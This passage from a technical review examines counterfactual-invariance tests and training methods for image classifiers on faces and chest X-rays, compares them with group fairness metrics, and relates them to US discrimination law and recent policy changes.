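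Each classifier received a reference score, expected counterfactual accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the expected prediction for a given race equals the average over all races. Classifiers with a score below 0.8 counted as biased, and the rest as close to invariant. A good test should reject most of the biased classifiers and few of the others.

| Data | Rejected, score below 0.8 | Rejected, score of about 0.8 or more |
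|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% |

Ma and colleagues tested the same classifiers with two group metrics, demographic parity and what they call equality of opportunity. Both metrics often failed to reject classifiers with low reference scores, and sometimes rejected more classifiers as the scores improved. Two other tests based on generated images did better. One used the same diffusion model without the step that removes race from the code, and the other used an adapted form of ImageCFGen. On the artificial data, both image-based tests still rejected at least a quarter of the near-invariant classifiers.

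The adapted ImageCFGen test is weaker by design because it checks only whether the average difference between the classifier's outputs for the reconstruction and the counterfactual is zero. This is signed bias again, so flips in opposite directions cancel. The test's poorer results may therefore come from the choice of statistic as well as from the images.

### What the rejection rates mean

For a classifier that always answers "yes" or "no", the reference score is the share of patients whose diagnosis doesn't depend on race. This is because the answer for a given race can equal the average over all races only if the answer is the same for every race. A score below 0.8 means that race changes the diagnosis of more than a fifth of patients. Detecting 96% of such classifiers is less impressive than it sounds, because a hospital would want to know about much milder effects.

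For the same reason, some of the rejections in the last column are correct. A classifier with a score of 0.85 changes its diagnosis for 15% of patients, so a test of exact invariance should reject it. Ma and colleagues count such rejections as false alarms, which may explain why their rates of 15% to 22% are far above the 5% that a threshold of 0.05 should allow. Measuring the true rate of false alarms would require classifiers that are exactly invariant.

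Random variation in the images is another possible cause. Ma and colleagues reduced the noise in their diffusion model because too much variation would spoil the counterfactuals. If each version of an X-ray still has its own noise, a patient's score may move from 0.3 to 0.5 by chance, which adds 0.01 to the statistic, just as it would if race had caused the change. Generating two versions with the same race would show how much the noise contributes.

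A deeper problem with the results on real X-rays is that the reference score and the test use the same generator. On artificial data, the score comes from the true counterfactuals. These aren't available for CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, so Ma and colleagues computed the score with the codes from their diffusion model. If the generator makes hearts look larger whenever it changes a patient's race to Black, both the score and the test will count the resulting change in the cardiomegaly classifier's predictions as a failure of invariance. Their agreement shows that the test detects what the generator changes, but not that the generator changes only race. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't fully capture true causal effects.

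A network trained to tell real X-rays from generated ones did little better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58. A race detector separated real X-rays of two groups with an AUC of at least 0.96, but its AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.59 when converted images replaced one of the groups. When the generator had to produce X-rays of a given race, a detector recognised that race in 89% to 94% of them. These are good results, but the real-versus-generated test used only healthy patients, so it can't show whether a conversion adds or removes signs of disease.

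A conversion might change the disease as well as the race. Ma and colleagues found that race correlates significantly with all five conditions in CheXpert. If a code contains no information about race, it can't fully determine a condition that is more common in one race than another, because the code would then reveal something about race. The generator has to fill in the missing information and may do so from the target race, which would sometimes change the disease. A correct classifier would then change its answer. No classifier on either dataset reached the near-invariant range for pleural effusion. The classifiers could really depend on race, but Xing and colleagues' comparison of X-ray generators suggests another explanation, since every generator they tried often altered the signs of effusion.

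### An uneven contest with group metrics

Ma and colleagues conclude that their test outperforms demographic parity and equality of opportunity. But they score all three by how well they track expected counterfactual accuracy, which the two group metrics aren't designed to measure. Because race correlates with disease in CheXpert, a classifier that diagnosed everyone correctly would violate demographic parity. A parity test should reject that classifier, even though rejecting it is wrong by the standard of invariance. The invariance test would probably do badly too if it were scored on how well it finds gaps in true positive rates.

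The paper also defines equality of opportunity inconsistently. The text describes equal true positive rates, but the formula conditions on Y = y without fixing y at 1. If the formula has to hold for both values of y, it is equalized odds. Elsewhere, the paper describes equality of opportunity as an individual criterion that depends on judging which cases are similar, which fits Dwork and colleagues' rule about similar people rather than Hardt and colleagues' criterion. The paper doesn't make clear which version the experiments used.

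The statistical method also puts the group metrics at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues apply a paired t-test to them too, but Black and White patients have no natural pairing. They then combine the p-values from the three comparisons between races by taking the geometric mean. If the three p-values were independent and no gaps existed, their geometric mean would fall below 0.05 only about 0.6% of the time. The comparisons share patients, so the exact figure will differ, but the method probably makes rejection less likely under the group metrics.

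The 100 classifiers per dataset consist of ten network designs, with ten snapshots of each from the later part of training. Snapshots from one training run tend to make similar errors, so together they provide evidence closer to that from ten independent classifiers than from a hundred.

### A p-value is not an effect size

Even a perfect test of exact invariance would not measure how much race affects the predictions, which is what a hospital most needs to know. A p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the sample. Suppose changing the attribute raises the score by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between patients. With 100 pairs, the average is about 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the test does not reject invariance. With 10,000 pairs, the same effect is about 6.7 standard errors from zero, and the test rejects invariance with near certainty.

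Calling a classifier biased whenever p < 0.05 can also put nearly identical results into different categories. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues report results for individual classifiers on CheXpert. One network's cardiomegaly predictions have a p-value of 0.0484, and another's predictions for atelectasis (partial lung collapse) have a p-value of 0.0510. By their reading, the first isn't invariant and the second is. A high p-value may also mean only that the sample was too small to detect bias.

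Results in the same appendix raise doubt about what the test measured. Of the 50 combinations of network and condition on CheXpert, 30 are significant, half with positive t-statistics and half with negative. If the test compared the two terms of a variance, with the same weight for each race in both, all the significant results should have the same sign. Mixed signs fit a test of whether predictions rise or fall on average, in which opposite changes cancel. Anyone relying on the method would do well to check the published code before comparing results.

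An auditor can avoid most of these difficulties by reporting the flip rate, or the average variance, with its margin of error. To test whether a classifier is close enough to invariant, the auditor can set a maximum flip rate in advance and check whether the data rule out a higher one. With 230 pairs and a limit of 5%, the classifier passes at 95% confidence only if five or fewer predictions flip. Six flips are only 2.6% of the pairs, but a classifier with a true flip rate of 5% would produce six or fewer about 5.6% of the time, which is slightly too often to rule that rate out. A small sample therefore makes it harder for a developer to show invariance, whereas in a test like Ma and colleagues' it makes a biased classifier more likely to pass.

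## Training for invariance and what it does to group metrics

When an audit finds that a classifier's predictions flip too often, developers can retrain it. Ordinary training minimises a loss, usually cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51. To train for invariance, developers can add counterfactual images to the training data or a penalty to the loss.

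### Augmentation and pairing

Augmentation adds a counterfactual version of each training image and gives it the original's label. If x' is the counterfactual of x and CE is the cross-entropy, each pair costs

CE( f(x), y ) + CE( f(x'), y )

Copying an image's label to its counterfactual assumes that the attribute doesn't affect the label. This assumption is reasonable for smiles but not for a disease that male physiology makes more likely, since the female counterfactual of a sick man might be healthy.

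Augmentation never compares the two outputs with each other. Pairing does, by adding this penalty to the cross-entropy:

λ × average of ( g(x) − g(x') )²

Here λ is a weight the developer chooses, and g(x) is typically the network's logit, the logarithm of the odds it gives to "yes". Dash and colleagues use the reconstruction in place of the photograph x, as they do in their audit.

The penalty ignores the labels, so a classifier that gives every image the same score has a penalty of zero, and only the cross-entropy keeps training from producing such a classifier. The penalty also depends on the size of the logit difference, not on whether the decision flips. Scores of 0.95 and 0.65 have a squared logit difference of 5.4, while scores of 0.48 and 0.52 have a squared difference of only 0.03, but only the second pair flips at a threshold of 0.5. Pairing therefore acts mainly on large changes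 in score, and borderline faces may continue to flip.

Cheong, Kalkan and Gunes, in *Counterfactual Fairness for Facial Expression Recognition*, combined the two methods. Their loss includes the cross-entropy for the original and counterfactual images, plus a penalty if the classifier gives the counterfactual a low probability of the class it predicted for the original. They trained networks to recognise seven facial expressions, using counterfactuals with lighter skin because their generator could not darken skin convincingly. The combined loss gave better results than augmentation alone on accuracy, statistical fairness and counterfactual fairness, so training for invariance did not worsen group metrics in their experiment.

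### Penalising statistical dependence

A developer without counterfactual images can instead penalise the statistical dependence that invariance rules out. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are the same. If the label causes the image, an invariant classifier satisfies equalized odds, so the penalty compares groups with the same label:

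MMD( outputs for A = 0, Y = 0; outputs for A = 1, Y = 0 ) + MMD( outputs for A = 0, Y = 1; outputs for A = 1, Y = 1 )

If the causal graph implies demographic parity instead, a single penalty term compares the two groups as a whole. The developer computes the penalty on each small batch of training images. This could be a problem for rare combinations such as blond men in CelebA, because many batches may contain few or no such images.

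A penalty that is too large makes the model useless. In one of Veitch and colleagues' text experiments, models trained with such a penalty gave every input the same answer, and accuracy in the worst group fell to zero.

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, developed a more general penalty that also handles continuous attributes, such as age. Their loss is

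prediction loss + γ × HSCIC( f(X), A and W | S )

W is the evidence about the case, and S is a set of variables that accounts for the confounding. HSCIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion, is zero only if the prediction is independent of A and W when S is held fixed. The suggested way to choose the weight γ is to train an unconstrained model, decide how much accuracy to give up, and search for the largest γ that keeps the loss of accuracy within that limit.

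They tested the penalty on dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, with horizontal position as the attribute. They had written the equations behind the outcome themselves, so they could compute true counterfactuals. As γ increased, the effect of position on the predictions fell almost to zero, while the prediction error rose. The network also received each drawing's other variables, such as shape and colour, which seldom come with photographs. The penalty made training between two and several hundred times slower. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes a more efficient penalty and tests it on the same group's benchmarks and on images.

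The main objection to all these penalties is Fawkes and Evans's proof that independence does not limit the number of flips. Quinzan and colleagues accept the proof but point out that they require only equal distributions, not equal outcomes for each person. Even for equal distributions, they need to know the causal graph and assume that different noise values always produce different observations.

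A dependence penalty can also remove more information than invariance requires. Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the input that A does not affect is related to A only through the label, if at all. If that part and A also share a common cause, the penalty discards information that an invariant classifier could use, such as hair length in Jung and colleagues' causal model. Discarding it can still help to equalise group rates.

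### How pairing reduced the preference for pale skin

Dash and colleagues used pairing to retrain their attractiveness classifier, which had favoured pale skin. They set λ to 1 and chose the least biased of the versions that were at least 80% accurate.

| Edit | Signed bias before | Signed bias after |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair, pale skin | 0.159 | 0.032 |
| Blond hair, pale skin | 0.077 | −0.041 |
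| Brown hair, pale skin | 0.154 | 0.012 |

The values before retraining differ slightly from those in their audit. Retraining lowered accuracy only from 82.6% to 82.3%. All three biases are now within the limit of 0.05, although the blond hair bias has changed direction.

Opposite flips cancel in the signed bias, and Dash and colleagues give no flip rate for the retrained classifier. In the audit, 18% of predictions flipped when faces received black hair and pale skin. The same flip rate would produce a bias of 0.032 if 10.6% of outputs changed to "attractive" and 7.4% changed the other way. The number of flips probably fell, because the squared differences in the penalty can't cancel. But we can conclude from these figures only that the average preference for pale skin almost disappeared, not what happened to the gaps between groups.

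### Fewer flips without a smaller gap

Jung and colleagues, who presented their study at NeurIPS in 2024 and posted it online in July 2026, measured both flips and group gaps. They trained classifiers on unchecked InstructPix2Pix edits to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and averaged the results over four training runs. They measured flip rates on the 230 and 144 pairs that annotators had accepted, and the equalized-odds gap on the original test photographs. This gap is the larger of the differences between the groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate.

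| Data | Training | Flip rate | Equalized-odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary | 10.26% | 47.10 | 95.53% |
| CelebA | Augmentation | 4.65% | 44.71 | 95.41% |
| CelebA | Pairing | 2.53% | 51.01 | 94.10% |
| LFW | Ordinary | 18.06% | 7.66 | 90.85% |
| LFW | Augmentation | 12.15% | 7.86 | 90.34% |
| LFW | Pairing | 9.20% | 8.74 | 89.77% |

Pairing removed three quarters of the flips on CelebA and half of those on LFW, but the gaps grew slightly. This growth is uncertain, because the CelebA gap rose by 3.9 points, less than its standard deviation of 5.57 points between runs of ordinary training. It is safer to conclude only that pairing did not close the gap.

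The flip rates may somewhat overstate how well augmentation and pairing work, because InstructPix2Pix produced both the training and test edits. A network could learn to ignore both the person's sex and the traces that the editor leaves on a picture. Testing the network on edits from a different generator would separate these two effects.

### How hair length keeps the gap open

Jung and colleagues explain the remaining gap with a theorem about features that correlate with the attribute but are not caused by it. Let X_Y be the part of the image that shows the label and X_G the part that shows such a feature, here hair length. For an invariant classifier and people with label y,

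| P( f(X) = 1 | A = 0, Y = y ) − P( f(X) = 1 | A = 1, Y = y ) | ≤ average over X_Y of the largest difference in P( f(X) = 1 | X_Y, X_G ) between any two values of X_G

An invariant classifier's output can't depend on the features that sex causes, so it depends only on X_Y and X_G (hair length). Among people with the same label, X_Y has the same distribution in both groups by assumption. Any gap between the groups must therefore come from hair length and can't exceed its greatest effect on the output.

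Suppose an invariant classifier recognises 90% of blond people with long hair but only 40% of those with short hair, and that long hair never makes it miss someone it would otherwise recognise. The theorem then limits the gap to 50 points. If 80% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, the true positive rates are

women: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

men: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%

The gap is 35 points, although changing a person's sex would never change the output. If equal shares of blond men and women had long hair, the gap would be zero, even though the theorem would still allow a gap of up to 50 points. Relying on hair length can therefore leave a gap but doesn't have to. The theorem guarantees a gap of zero only if the classifier ignores hair length.

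This doesn't contradict Veitch and colleagues' theorem for labels that cause the image, because hair length connects sex to the unaffected part of the image by a path that doesn't run through the label.

Jung and colleagues also assume that sex and the label are unrelated, which is false for blond hair in CelebA, where most blond people are women. But the proof needs only the weaker assumption that X_Y is independent of sex and hair length given the label. Even that assumption could fail if, for example, men labelled blond tend to have darker hair than women labelled blond.

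### Testing the explanation with edited hair and added noise

Jung and colleagues edited 160 CelebA photographs to test whether their classifiers relied on hair length. They painted rough strokes on each photograph by hand, using the hair colour to lengthen the hair or the background colour to shorten it, and a diffusion model made the strokes realistic. The edits flipped 15.27% of predictions after ordinary training and 20.37% after pairing.

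They suggest that sex and hair length are both shortcuts (easy cues that help predict blond hair), and that a network prevented from using one relies more on the other. The increase fits this explanation, but it is only about eight photographs out of 160. Hair length may not be the only other shortcut. They recovered hats (72.63% accuracy) and fringes (68.07%) more accurately than hair length (64.93%) from the internal features of the network trained with pairing.

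An experiment with artificial bias gives stronger support. Jung and colleagues built a dataset called CIFAR-10B from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into two groups of five and added random speckle, the "sensitive attribute", to 20% of the images in one group and 80% of those in the other. A change in contrast stood in for hair length, and they varied how strongly it correlated with the speckle. Because they added both features themselves, they could make exact counterfactuals.

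Pairing kept the flip rate low at every level of correlation, but the equalized-odds gap widened as the correlation grew. The table shows the results when speckle and contrast matched in 80% of images. It includes distillation, the remedy Jung and colleagues propose.

| Training | Flips when speckle changes | Flips when contrast changes | Equalized-odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.90% | 21.38% | 27.46 | 78.01% |
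| Pairing | 2.05% | 41.46% | 33.23 | 75.26% |
| Distillation | 2.85% | 11.66% | 7.30 | 78.49% |

After pairing, the network's output barely depended on the speckle but was about twice as sensitive to contrast, as we would expect if the network had replaced one shortcut with the other.

### Distillation from an averaged teacher

In knowledge distillation, a new network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Jung and colleagues use an ordinary classifier as the teacher and average its outputs for the two images in each pair:

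t = ½ ( teacher(x) + teacher(x') )

The student's outputs for both images should match this target, so the penalty is

½ × average of ( ‖student(x) − t‖² + ‖student(x') − t‖² )

The full loss adds this penalty, with its own weight, to the cross-entropy and the pairing penalty. If the teacher gives a logit of 3 to a woman's photograph and 1 to her male counterfactual, the student learns to give 2 to both. Averaging removes the teacher's response to sex but keeps its response to everything else, including hair length. The teacher should therefore rely on hair length as little as possible, which is why it is an ordinary classifier rather than one trained with pairing.

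On CelebA, distillation reduced the gap from 47.10 to 13.23 points and the flip rate from 10.26% to 4.44%. Hair edits flipped 10.85% of predictions. On LFW, the gap fell to 1.88 points and the flip rate to 7.94%.

Experiments with other teachers support the explanation. When Jung and colleagues used a CelebA teacher that was trained with pairing and relied more on hair length, the student's gap was 34.49 points instead of 13.23. On CIFAR-10B, the student's gap shrank steadily as the teacher became less sensitive to contrast. Averaging also seems to matter, since combining pairing with a standard form of distillation left a gap of 33.98 points on CelebA. But students often relied less on the correlated feature than their teachers did, which imitation alone can't explain.

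The improvement came with a drop in accuracy on CelebA from 95.53% to 93.08%, which means about 55% more errors. Jung and colleagues intended to consider only models that kept at least 98% of the ordinary classifier's accuracy, or about 93.6%. The distilled model falls slightly short of this on the test photographs, perhaps because they applied the rule to a separate validation set.

They don't report true and false positive rates for each sex, so we can't directly rule out levelling down. Accuracy on the edited CelebA pictures, where blond men are less rare than in the full dataset, rose from 77.22% to 90.08%, which suggests real improvement. However, the equalized-odds gap on those pictures was wider, at 21.86 points compared with 15.92 for the ordinary classifier.

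Faulty training edits weaken the method without ruining it. On CIFAR-10B, Jung and colleagues replaced some of the counterfactuals with images in which almost nothing had changed or the label had changed too. With 60% faulty images, the flip rate was still only 3.01%, but the gap rose from 7.30 to 14.94 points. This matters for the face experiments because annotators rejected more than two thirds of the test edits and nobody checked the training edits.

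### Do group-fairness methods leave flips unchanged?

Jung and colleagues also tested methods designed to close group gaps and concluded that these have minimal impact on flips. Their table supports this conclusion for LFW but not for CelebA.

| Training | CelebA flip rate | CelebA gap | CelebA accuracy | LFW flip rate | LFW gap | LFW accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26% | 47.10 | 95.53% | 18.06% | 7.66 | 90.85% |
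| Data balancing | 9.13% | 42.95 | 95.44% | 18.19% | 6.75 | 90.43% |
| Reweighting | 5.50% | 24.21 | 95.16% | 18.68% | 6.92 | 90.87% |
| Covariance penalty | 7.72% | 34.04 | 94.42% | 16.43% | 6.99 | 90.85% |
| Distillation with MMD | 4.61% | 19.00 | 94.37% | 16.07% | 2.15 | 90.47% |
| Repeated reweighting | 6.24% | 22.61 | 94.92% | 15.76% | 3.56 | 90.71% |
| Jung and colleagues' distillation | 4.44% | 13.23 | 93.08% | 7.94% | 1.88 | 89.26% |

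Reweighting gives more weight to rare combinations of sex and label. For example, if half the people in a dataset are men and 15% of all people are blond, 7.5% would be blond men if sex and hair color were unrelated. If only 0.5% are, each blond man counts 15 times. On CelebA, reweighting cut the flip rate from 10.26% to 5.50% and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It used no edited images, so the network can't have reduced its flip rate by learning to ignore traces left by the image editor.

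Reweighting may work better on CelebA because sex strongly predicts blond hair there. Giving blond men more weight makes sex less useful for the network's predictions. The much smaller gap on LFW suggests that sex is a weaker predictor of smiling, so reweighting would have little to correct.

Jung and colleagues claim that the methods had minimal impact on flips, and infer that the faithfulness assumption fails in both datasets. Under this assumption, a classifier whose group rates match exactly must be invariant. But none of these classifiers had exactly matching rates, so their remaining flips don't test the assumption. On CelebA, the three methods that reduced the gap most also cut the flip rate by 39% to 55%, which is closer to what one would expect under faithfulness.

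The results in the table support Jung and colleagues' distillation less strongly on CelebA than on LFW. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, which combines distillation with an MMD penalty, had nearly the same flip rate on CelebA as the new method and was 1.3 points more accurate, though its gap was larger. When they added counterfactual images to the earlier method's training data, the flip rate was 3.87%, the gap 14.36 points and the accuracy 93.78%. That gap differs from the new method's by about one point, which is well within the variation between runs. On LFW, however, the earlier method with counterfactual images had a flip rate of 19.36%, while the new method reduced both flips and gap.

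The comparison isn't entirely even, because Jung and colleagues chose settings for the group-fairness methods that gave the smallest gap, and settings for the other methods that gave the fewest flips. Pairing might have had a smaller gap if they had chosen its settings to minimize the gap. The new method had the smallest gap on both face datasets even though they chose its settings to minimize flips.

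### What two face datasets can show

These results show that training an image classifier to flip its predictions less often doesn't always close group gaps. They can't establish how often the gaps remain, because both datasets contain faces, sex was the only sensitive attribute, and all the face classifiers used the same small network design, ResNet-18. Cheong and colleagues' results for skin tone suggest the opposite, but they also trained on the labels of the counterfactual images, which Jung and colleagues' version of pairing doesn't use.

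The theorem isn't specific to faces, so it applies more widely than the experiments. In a chest X-ray dataset, scanner type could have the same role as hair length. If one hospital treats mostly Black patients and has an older machine, race correlates with the machine's traces in the image without causing them. A classifier could then be invariant to race and still miss disease more often in Black patients, because it does worse on images from the older machine. Whether this happens in a real hospital depends on how much the classifier relies on those traces, which a developer can test by comparing error rates across scanners within each racial group.

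## Choosing a criterion for a given purpose

Retraining a classifier so that fewer of its predictions change when the protected attribute is changed may not narrow the gaps between groups. An auditor therefore has to decide which problem matters more for the intended use, and that depends on what a rejected applicant, a hospital or a regulator wants to know.

| Question | Criterion | Evidence needed | What it can miss |
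|---|---|---|---|
| Would this person's result have been different with another sex or race? | Counterfactual invariance | Valid counterfactual images and a causal model | Gaps due to features that only correlate with the attribute; poor accuracy |
| Do groups get positive results at different rates? | Demographic parity | Predictions and each person's group | Bad choices within a group; flips that cancel out |
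| Does the classifier miss more true cases in one group? | Equality of opportunity | Predictions, groups and accurate labels | False positives; biased labels; flips |
| Do both kinds of error differ between groups? | Equalized odds | The same, with enough negative cases as well | Biased labels; flips |

The criterion in every row of the table requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that people in image datasets have seldom supplied this information themselves, so most group labels only reflect how annotators perceived them.

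### Face analysis in hiring

Suppose an employer uses software that scores applicants' faces for friendliness in recorded interviews, and invites everyone above a threshold to a second round. A rejected woman who wonders whether a man would have been invited in her place is asking a counterfactual question. To answer it, an auditor needs images from her interview, male versions of them and a list of the features that changed. If hair length was kept the same, the test will miss a preference for short hair. The test also can't show whether looking friendly is relevant to the job.

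Testing for demographic parity requires only the invitation decisions and the applicants' recorded sex. If the software invites 120 of 400 men (30%) and 84 of 400 women (21%), the women's rate is 70% of the men's. These rates alone don't show whether any women lost an invitation because of their sex, or which women did.

Equality of opportunity is hard to measure in hiring, though it seems well suited to it. The label would have to be something like later job performance, which the employer observes only for the people it hires, so good applicants whom the software rejected never get a label. The employer could hire some low scorers at random to see how they perform, but few employers would. Selection rates are therefore the practical starting point, with counterfactual tests to investigate individual complaints.

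### A chest X-ray classifier

In a hospital, the worst error is usually missing a disease, so the auditor should start with equality of opportunity and report false positive rates too. The labels should come from something other than the radiologists' reports that trained the classifier, such as laboratory tests or follow-up scans. Otherwise the audit will miss any patients whom both the radiologists and the classifier overlooked. The audit also needs enough ill patients in each group to give a usable margin of error.

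Demographic parity is the wrong target for a diagnostic classifier if the disease is more common in one group. Failing to meet it can still be a warning sign when the labels are doubtful. If blood tests show that the disease is equally common in two groups but the classifier finds it half as often in one as in the other, the hospital has a reason to investigate.

A counterfactual test could find patients whose diagnosis depends on their race even when error rates match across racial groups. But nobody knows which features of an X-ray reveal race, and current generators often alter signs of disease along with the attribute they are meant to change. For now, if editing an X-ray flips the diagnosis, that is a reason to examine the scanner, the generator and the classifier, but it isn't good evidence of what would have happened to that patient had their race been different.

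### Face verification and NIST's measurements

A face verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at an automatic passport gate. A false match accepts an impostor, and a false non-match rejects the genuine traveller. Equalized odds requires the rates of both errors to be equal across groups. If the positive label means "same person", equality of opportunity covers only false non-matches, so a system could satisfy it while accepting impostors more often for one group. Demographic parity is of little use here because the share of accepted attempts depends on how many impostors try.

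Counterfactual tests are hard to apply to face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. If the auditor changes the person's sex in only one photograph, the pair no longer shows the same person, and a correct system should reject it. Changing both photographs works only if the edits produce the same fictional person. If they produce two different people, the rejection results from an error in the image generation.

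The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured error rates by group for 189 face recognition algorithms, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*, 2019). False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while false non-match rates often differed by a factor of less than three. Many algorithms made the most false matches on African and East Asian faces. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data may matter, though the study couldn't establish the cause. For some photographs, the study used country of birth as a proxy for race.

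NIST's use of ratios suits rare errors. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another. An impostor is then 100 times as likely to succeed against the second group, but the gap is less than 0.1 percentage points and would look negligible in a table of equalized-odds gaps. A later NIST report, from 2022, discusses dividing the highest group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. In this example the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, so the measure would be 10.

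### "Because of sex" in US law

In US employment law, the concept closest to counterfactual invariance is but-for causation. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against an individual "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), which concerned employees who lost their jobs for being gay or transgender, the Supreme Court majority explained that the but-for test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

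The Supreme Court also held that treating men and women equally as groups is no defence. It cited an earlier case in which an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women tend to live longer. The policy treated the groups evenly, but it was unlawful because it charged individual women more for being women. An employer therefore can't answer a complaint of this kind by showing that its software satisfies demographic parity. An employer can also break the law without knowing an applicant's sex, if it has intentionally set a rule that makes hiring depend on sex.

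The legal test differs from the technical one in what it holds fixed. The employers in *Bostock* argued that they would have treated gay men and gay women alike. The Court instead compared a man with a woman who had the same traits:

| Held fixed | Counterfactual version of a man attracted to men | Result under the employer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction to men | A woman attracted to men | Keeps her job |
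| Being gay | A woman attracted to women | Loses her job |

Sex is a but-for cause in the first row but not in the second, and two auditors could similarly reach opposite conclusions about the same face. Three justices dissented, and legal scholars still dispute the reasoning. *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*, questions whether but-for causation is the right standard for discrimination law.

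Changing a person's sex in a structural causal model also updates everything that sex causes, whereas a court may hold some of those features fixed. If the interview software penalises broad jaws in men and women alike, it can fail the invariance test, because changing an applicant's sex in Jung and colleagues' causal model also changes the jaw. A court that compared a man and a woman with equally broad jaws might find no difference in treatment.

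A disparate-treatment case also requires that the employer treated people differently on purpose. A flipped prediction can show that sex changed the software's output, but not that the employer intended it to. If the employer keeps using the software after seeing the audit, the flips may become more relevant to intent.

Counterfactual invariance and the but-for test can also give different results when the effect of sex is small. If changing applicants' sex changes only 0.01% of decisions, the classifier is close to invariant, but each affected applicant may still have a claim. A classifier that lowers an applicant's score from 0.3 to 0.2 because of her sex violates invariance, but if the cutoff is above 0.3, she would have been rejected anyway, so her sex wasn't a but-for cause of the rejection. Since 1991, Title VII has also allowed claims where sex was only a "motivating factor", which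 is closer to a change in score than to a change in the decision.

### What statistics prove about one case

The Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) shows how little a group gap may prove about an individual. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a White police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. It reported these rates of death sentences:

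| Defendant | White victim | Black victim | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 22% | 1% | 4% |
| White | 8% | 3% | 7% |

White defendants have the higher overall rate in the last column, but the percentages imply that about four in five of them had a White victim, compared with about one in seven Black defendants. An auditor who compared only the overall rates, as demographic parity does, could have concluded that courts treated White defendants more harshly, and would have missed the high rate for Black defendants with White victims. In one of the study's models, which adjusted for 39 non-racial variables, killing a White victim made a death sentence 4.3 times as likely.

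The Supreme Court still rejected McCleskey's claim because the study didn't prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, as the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause requires. Statistics can still be useful in employment law, since the Court noted that it had accepted them as proof of intent under Title VII.

An auditor can run the same classifier on an edited photograph of the same applicant, whereas nobody could have retried McCleskey as a White man before the same jury. If the edit is valid, the result is evidence about that applicant's case. A claimant would still have to prove discriminatory purpose, and the Equal Protection Clause applies to government bodies, such as a police force that uses face recognition, rather than private employers.

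### Disparate impact after Executive Order 14281

Disparate impact is the legal counterpart of a group criterion. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer couldn't require a high school diploma or an intelligence test that excluded more Black workers and had no significant relation to job performance, even without intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

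1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In the first step, "causes" refers to how the group rates would change if the employer stopped using the software. An image audit instead tests how one applicant's score would change if her sex were different. Software that only passes on a gap from an earlier stage of hiring may not be the cause. The third step calls for comparing several classifiers on both accuracy and selection rates.

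The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, include the four-fifths rule. Under this rule of thumb, regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. *The Fairness Field Guide* describes a relaxed form of demographic parity that corresponds to this rule. The interview software, at 70%, would not meet the 80% threshold.

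President Trump set out to end disparate-impact liability in Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025 and published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. It uses "equality of opportunity" to mean treating people as individuals without regard to group outcomes, while Hardt and colleagues' criterion of the same name compares groups, so an auditor should say which one a claim refers to. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, argues that the order misunderstands the law.

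Federal agencies have since acted on the order. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Education Department dropped its own disparate impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*.

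For hiring, the most important step was a June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. It concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race. Under its reading, disparate impact matters only where it reveals a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an employer needs only a rational business purpose for a practice. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, called the opinion "legally flawed".

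The EEOC later sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It has also moved to end large employers' yearly reports on their workers' demographics (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). Those reports cover employees rather than applicants, so an employer auditing hiring software needs its own records in any case.

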